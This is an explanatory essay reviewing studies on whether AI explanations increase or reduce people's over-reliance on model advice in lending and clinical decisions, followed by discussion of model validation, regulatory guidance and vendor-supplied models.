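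Atf and Lewis write that they excluded qualitative studies that lacked the necessary statistics, but also that 30 of their 90 studies measured trust through interviews, observation and other qualitative methods. They don't explain how they got correlations from these 30. They also give two different sets of test statistics for what appears to be the same analysis. And a correlation doesn't show that explanations cause trust, because people who already like a system may rate it as both clearer and more trustworthy.

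If the correlation came from experiments with two equal groups, it would correspond to a standardised difference of about 0.4, more than four times Haag's 0.09 for accuracy. The studies are too different to compare exactly, but the two results suggest that explanations affect people's opinions of a system more than the quality of decisions.

### An experiment in which explanations increased over-reliance

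*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Each application listed eleven facts, such as income and credit history. Participants made ten decisions on their own, and after each one they saw a model's advice and could change their answer. The model was right 70% of the time.

One group saw only the advice. A second could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the facts and rerunning the model. The other three groups got the same explanations through chat assistants. One assistant followed a script, another also referred to the reasons participants had given for their first decision, and the third used a large language model.

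| Explanation | Accepted good advice | Resisted bad advice | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Chat about participants' own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| Chat with a language model | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

Every form of explanation made people much more likely to abandon a correct decision when the model was wrong. Only the scripted chat significantly increased their acceptance of good advice, and the differences in final accuracy were not significant. Every group would have done better by always copying the model. With about 61 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Each participant saw only about three pieces of bad advice, so individual scores for resisting it are very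 rough, but the drop in scores between groups is large.

People who used the language model were the worst at resisting bad advice and at naming the facts that mattered most to the credit model, as measured by SHAP. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something better than they do. A fluent conversation may strengthen that illusion.

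Explanations did not significantly change how reliable participants considered the system or how much they said they trusted it in general. The dashboard and the two simpler assistants only made it seem more understandable and predictable. If the bank had relied on a questionnaire alone, it would have seen little change in stated trust and missed that its clerks had become much worse at resisting bad advice.

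### Experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite result. In five studies with 731 participants in total, people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was harder, but when it was easy, people who saw explanations accepted wrong answers as often as those who saw only the AI's answer. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more money for being right.

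Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they could gain from it. Suppose an AI gives a participant the wrong answer to a maze 20% of the time, and she earns €2 for catching a mistake. Checking is worth 0.20 × €2 = €0.40 to her on average. If she has to check by solving the maze herself, and that feels like €1 worth of effort, she will accept the AI's answer. If an explanation reduces the effort of checking to €0.20, she will check. Raising the reward to €10 makes checking worth €2, so she would check even without an explanation.

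This probably accounts for much of the difference from the loan experiment. Someone who sees a proposed route through a maze can trace it to see whether it hits a wall. A clerk can see from SHAP values how the model arrived at a score, but she can't use them to check whether the applicant will repay. The tasks also differed in other ways, and the maze experiments used a simulated AI, so this interpretation is plausible but unproven.

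Research on chatbots has produced similar findings. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that explanations can make people rely more on a language model's answers, while sources can help them reject wrong ones. A reader can open a source and check whether it supports the answer. But explanations and sources can both make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice, for instance by making them wait for it. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier work in which such measures reduced reliance on both wrong and correct advice. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a bank that chose the system its clerks preferred could end up with a worse one.

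### When overruling a model helps

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested explanations and more detailed advice separately and together. People followed right advice or overruled wrong advice in 61.8% of cases with overall advice alone, 63.9% with explanations added, and 66.9% with both explanations and more detail. These shares rose because participants followed the AI more often and it was usually right. Participants were no better at distinguishing right advice from wrong.

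Participants overruled the AI in 30.5% of all cases. In 20.8% they overruled advice that was right, and in 9.7% advice that was wrong. These figures imply that the AI was right about 75% of the time. People overruled roughly 28% of its right advice and 39% of its wrong advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But because right advice was three times as common, their changes lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Overruling a model improves accuracy only if

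share of advice that is wrong × rate of overruling it > share that is right × rate of overruling it

The more accurate a model is, the harder it is for people to improve its results by overruling it. If a credit model is right 95% of the time and clerks overrule 10% of its correct decisions, they introduce 9.5 errors per hundred decisions. The model makes only five errors per hundred, so the clerks would make the results worse even if they corrected all five.

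The calculation changes if some mistakes matter more than others. Suppose doctors overrule a model's "harmless" diagnosis for 30 patients, of whom 25 have needless biopsies and five turn out to have melanoma. If missing a melanoma is ten times as bad as a needless biopsy, the doctors prevented harm equal to 50 needless biopsies and caused 25, so they were right to overrule the model even though most of their changes were wrong.

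People can also learn from experience how far to rely on a system. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the right answer after each question and within a few rounds adjusted their reliance on a language model to match its accuracy. The paper notes that such prompt feedback may be rare outside a laboratory, because it may take a long time to find out whether financial advice, for instance, was right.

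### Evidence from clinicians

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used people without relevant expertise, and experts might use explanations better. In *AI Knows Best?*, experienced tutors were wrong in 66.0% of cases when they saw only a wrong AI label, compared with 75.5% for online workers. But when the AI gave its reasoning without highlighting, the two groups did not differ significantly.

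Studies of whether explanations increase clinicians' trust in AI have mixed results. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies published up to March 2023. In five, explanations increased trust, and in three they had no effect. In the other two, they could raise or lower it, depending on factors such as how complex and coherent they were. In one of these two, 41 practitioners making chemotherapy decisions were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them recognise incorrect recommendations. Some practitioners skipped long explanations.

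*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies involving 861 clinicians. The table shows the studies that measured each outcome directly. "Safety" here mostly means whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong AI predictions.

| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
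| Clinicians understood the output | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Clinicians trusted the system | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clinicians found it useful | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Decisions improved | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety improved | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Studies found the best results when they asked clinicians about explanations and the worst when they tested safety, which few did. In one safety test, clinicians followed the AI's advice in 86% of the cases where it was deliberately wrong. The two studies that improved safety both used systems designed to make clinicians question the advice, one of them by presenting contrasting arguments.

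The row for decisions is also less encouraging than it looks, because some of these studies compared AI plus explanations with no AI at all. In one, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy without AI, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% when the AI also provided saliency maps. The review counts this as a positive effect, but the gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The studies are small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated most of them at high risk of bias.

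In one of the larger experiments, trust rose without a clear gain in accuracy. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, trained a network to look for features dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a mole. The network diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two of these features, and showed where they were on the image. The 116 clinicians in the study diagnosed moles first without help, then with the network's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation as well.

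The participants' accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless moles, was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the system's diagnosis and 73.2% with its explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant. With the explanation, their trust in the system rose by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. When the network was wrong, they agreed with it 67.9% of the time with the explanation and 63.0% without it. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped them reject the network's mistakes. All participants went through the stages in the same order, so some of the increase in trust may have come from growing familiarity with the system.

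The network's explanations used doctors' own terms and matched their reasoning about as well as two clinicians' reasons matched each other, so the network seems well suited to helping doctors. But a doctor may take an explanation that points to a familiar feature as confirmation, even if the feature isn't there or the mole is harmless.

### Whether opacity keeps organisations from adopting AI

The common claim that organisations hold back from AI because they can't understand it is based mostly on what people say they would do. Rosenbacke and colleagues include a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, in which those who found AI results easier to understand were more inclined to use them. This doesn't show that their hospitals would have bought or used a system if it had come with better explanations.

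The researchers on the 1990s pneumonia project decided against using their neural networks on patients because the networks were opaque, but US courts adopted COMPAS despite its opacity. These cases suggest that opacity matters most when the people deciding whether to use a system have a specific reason to fear a hidden fault and would be responsible for the harm.

Explanations can also discourage people from using a system. Several clinicians in the chemotherapy study said they would be reluctant to use the tool because some of the explanations took so much effort to understand. Staff may also disregard a system that their organisation has installed. Ud Din and colleagues describe an emergency department that gave 45 physicians an accurate model with heat maps during their normal work, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

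A Danish online psychiatry clinic shows a more gradual way to adopt AI. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025), Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues interviewed psychologists there as they tried a model on invented patient records. The model used questionnaires to estimate which of four treatments a patient needed, and showed its uncertainty and the evidence for and against each prediction. The psychologists were willing to rely on it for low-risk tasks, such as screening patients before an interview, as long as separate safety procedures flagged any risk of suicide. They also wanted continuing data on how well it worked. One clinic's experience is little evidence of how common such views are, but the conditions are sensible because they limit the damage the model can do and don't depend on anyone understanding it fully.

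### Independent validation

A bank sees thousands of a model's decisions and their results, so it can learn things about the model that no individual clerk can. But the team that built or bought the model has an interest in its success, so someone else should test it. In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance calling for "effective challenge", which means that informed people who are independent of the model's development look for its limitations and have enough influence to get it changed. The guidance divided validation into three parts: assessing whether the model's design is sound, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened.

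Opacity mainly affects the first part. A validator can question each line of a scorecard, but with a neural network she can assess only the data, the training method and the choice of inputs. She can do the other two parts for any model.

Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, published a new version of its model-risk guideline, E-23, in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027, applies to insurers as well as banks, and explicitly covers AI. Institutions are to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each one, and apply stricter controls to the riskier ones. A bank can therefore use an opaque model to sort customer emails with few checks, but demand much more evidence before using the same kind of model to decide on loans.

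In He and colleagues' experiment, people using a model made less accurate decisions than the model itself. A bank should therefore test its clerks and the model together, with and without explanations, as well as testing the model alone. It could include old applications that the model is known to have got wrong among the test cases and count how many of these mistakes the clerks catch. If 20 clerks each see ten such applications and accept the model's answer in 170 of the 200 cases, human review is not much of a safeguard, whatever the clerks say about their trust in the system.

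The bank should also record every time a clerk overrules the model and later compare the results, though it will have results only for the loans it made. A public body that decides on benefits has a similar problem. It may discover wrongful refusals when people appeal, but people who don't appeal may have been wrongly refused too.

### Models from outside suppliers

An organisation that buys a model may have to validate it without being able to inspect it. Under the 2011 US guidance, banks still had to validate such models, even if they lacked access to the supplier's code. They were expected to rely more on testing how the results changed with the inputs and on comparing the model with others. They also had to plan for losing the supplier.

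Models from different suppliers can share faults, for instance if three firms build their credit tools on the same language model. If a lender using one of these tools wrongly refuses a customer, lenders using the other two may do the same.

A supplier can also change the model after the bank has tested it. An update may raise average accuracy and still introduce mistakes that the clerks have not learned to expect, or make the explanations more persuasive. The bank therefore needs notice of each update and time to repeat its tests, including those with clerks, before it uses the new version for loan decisions.
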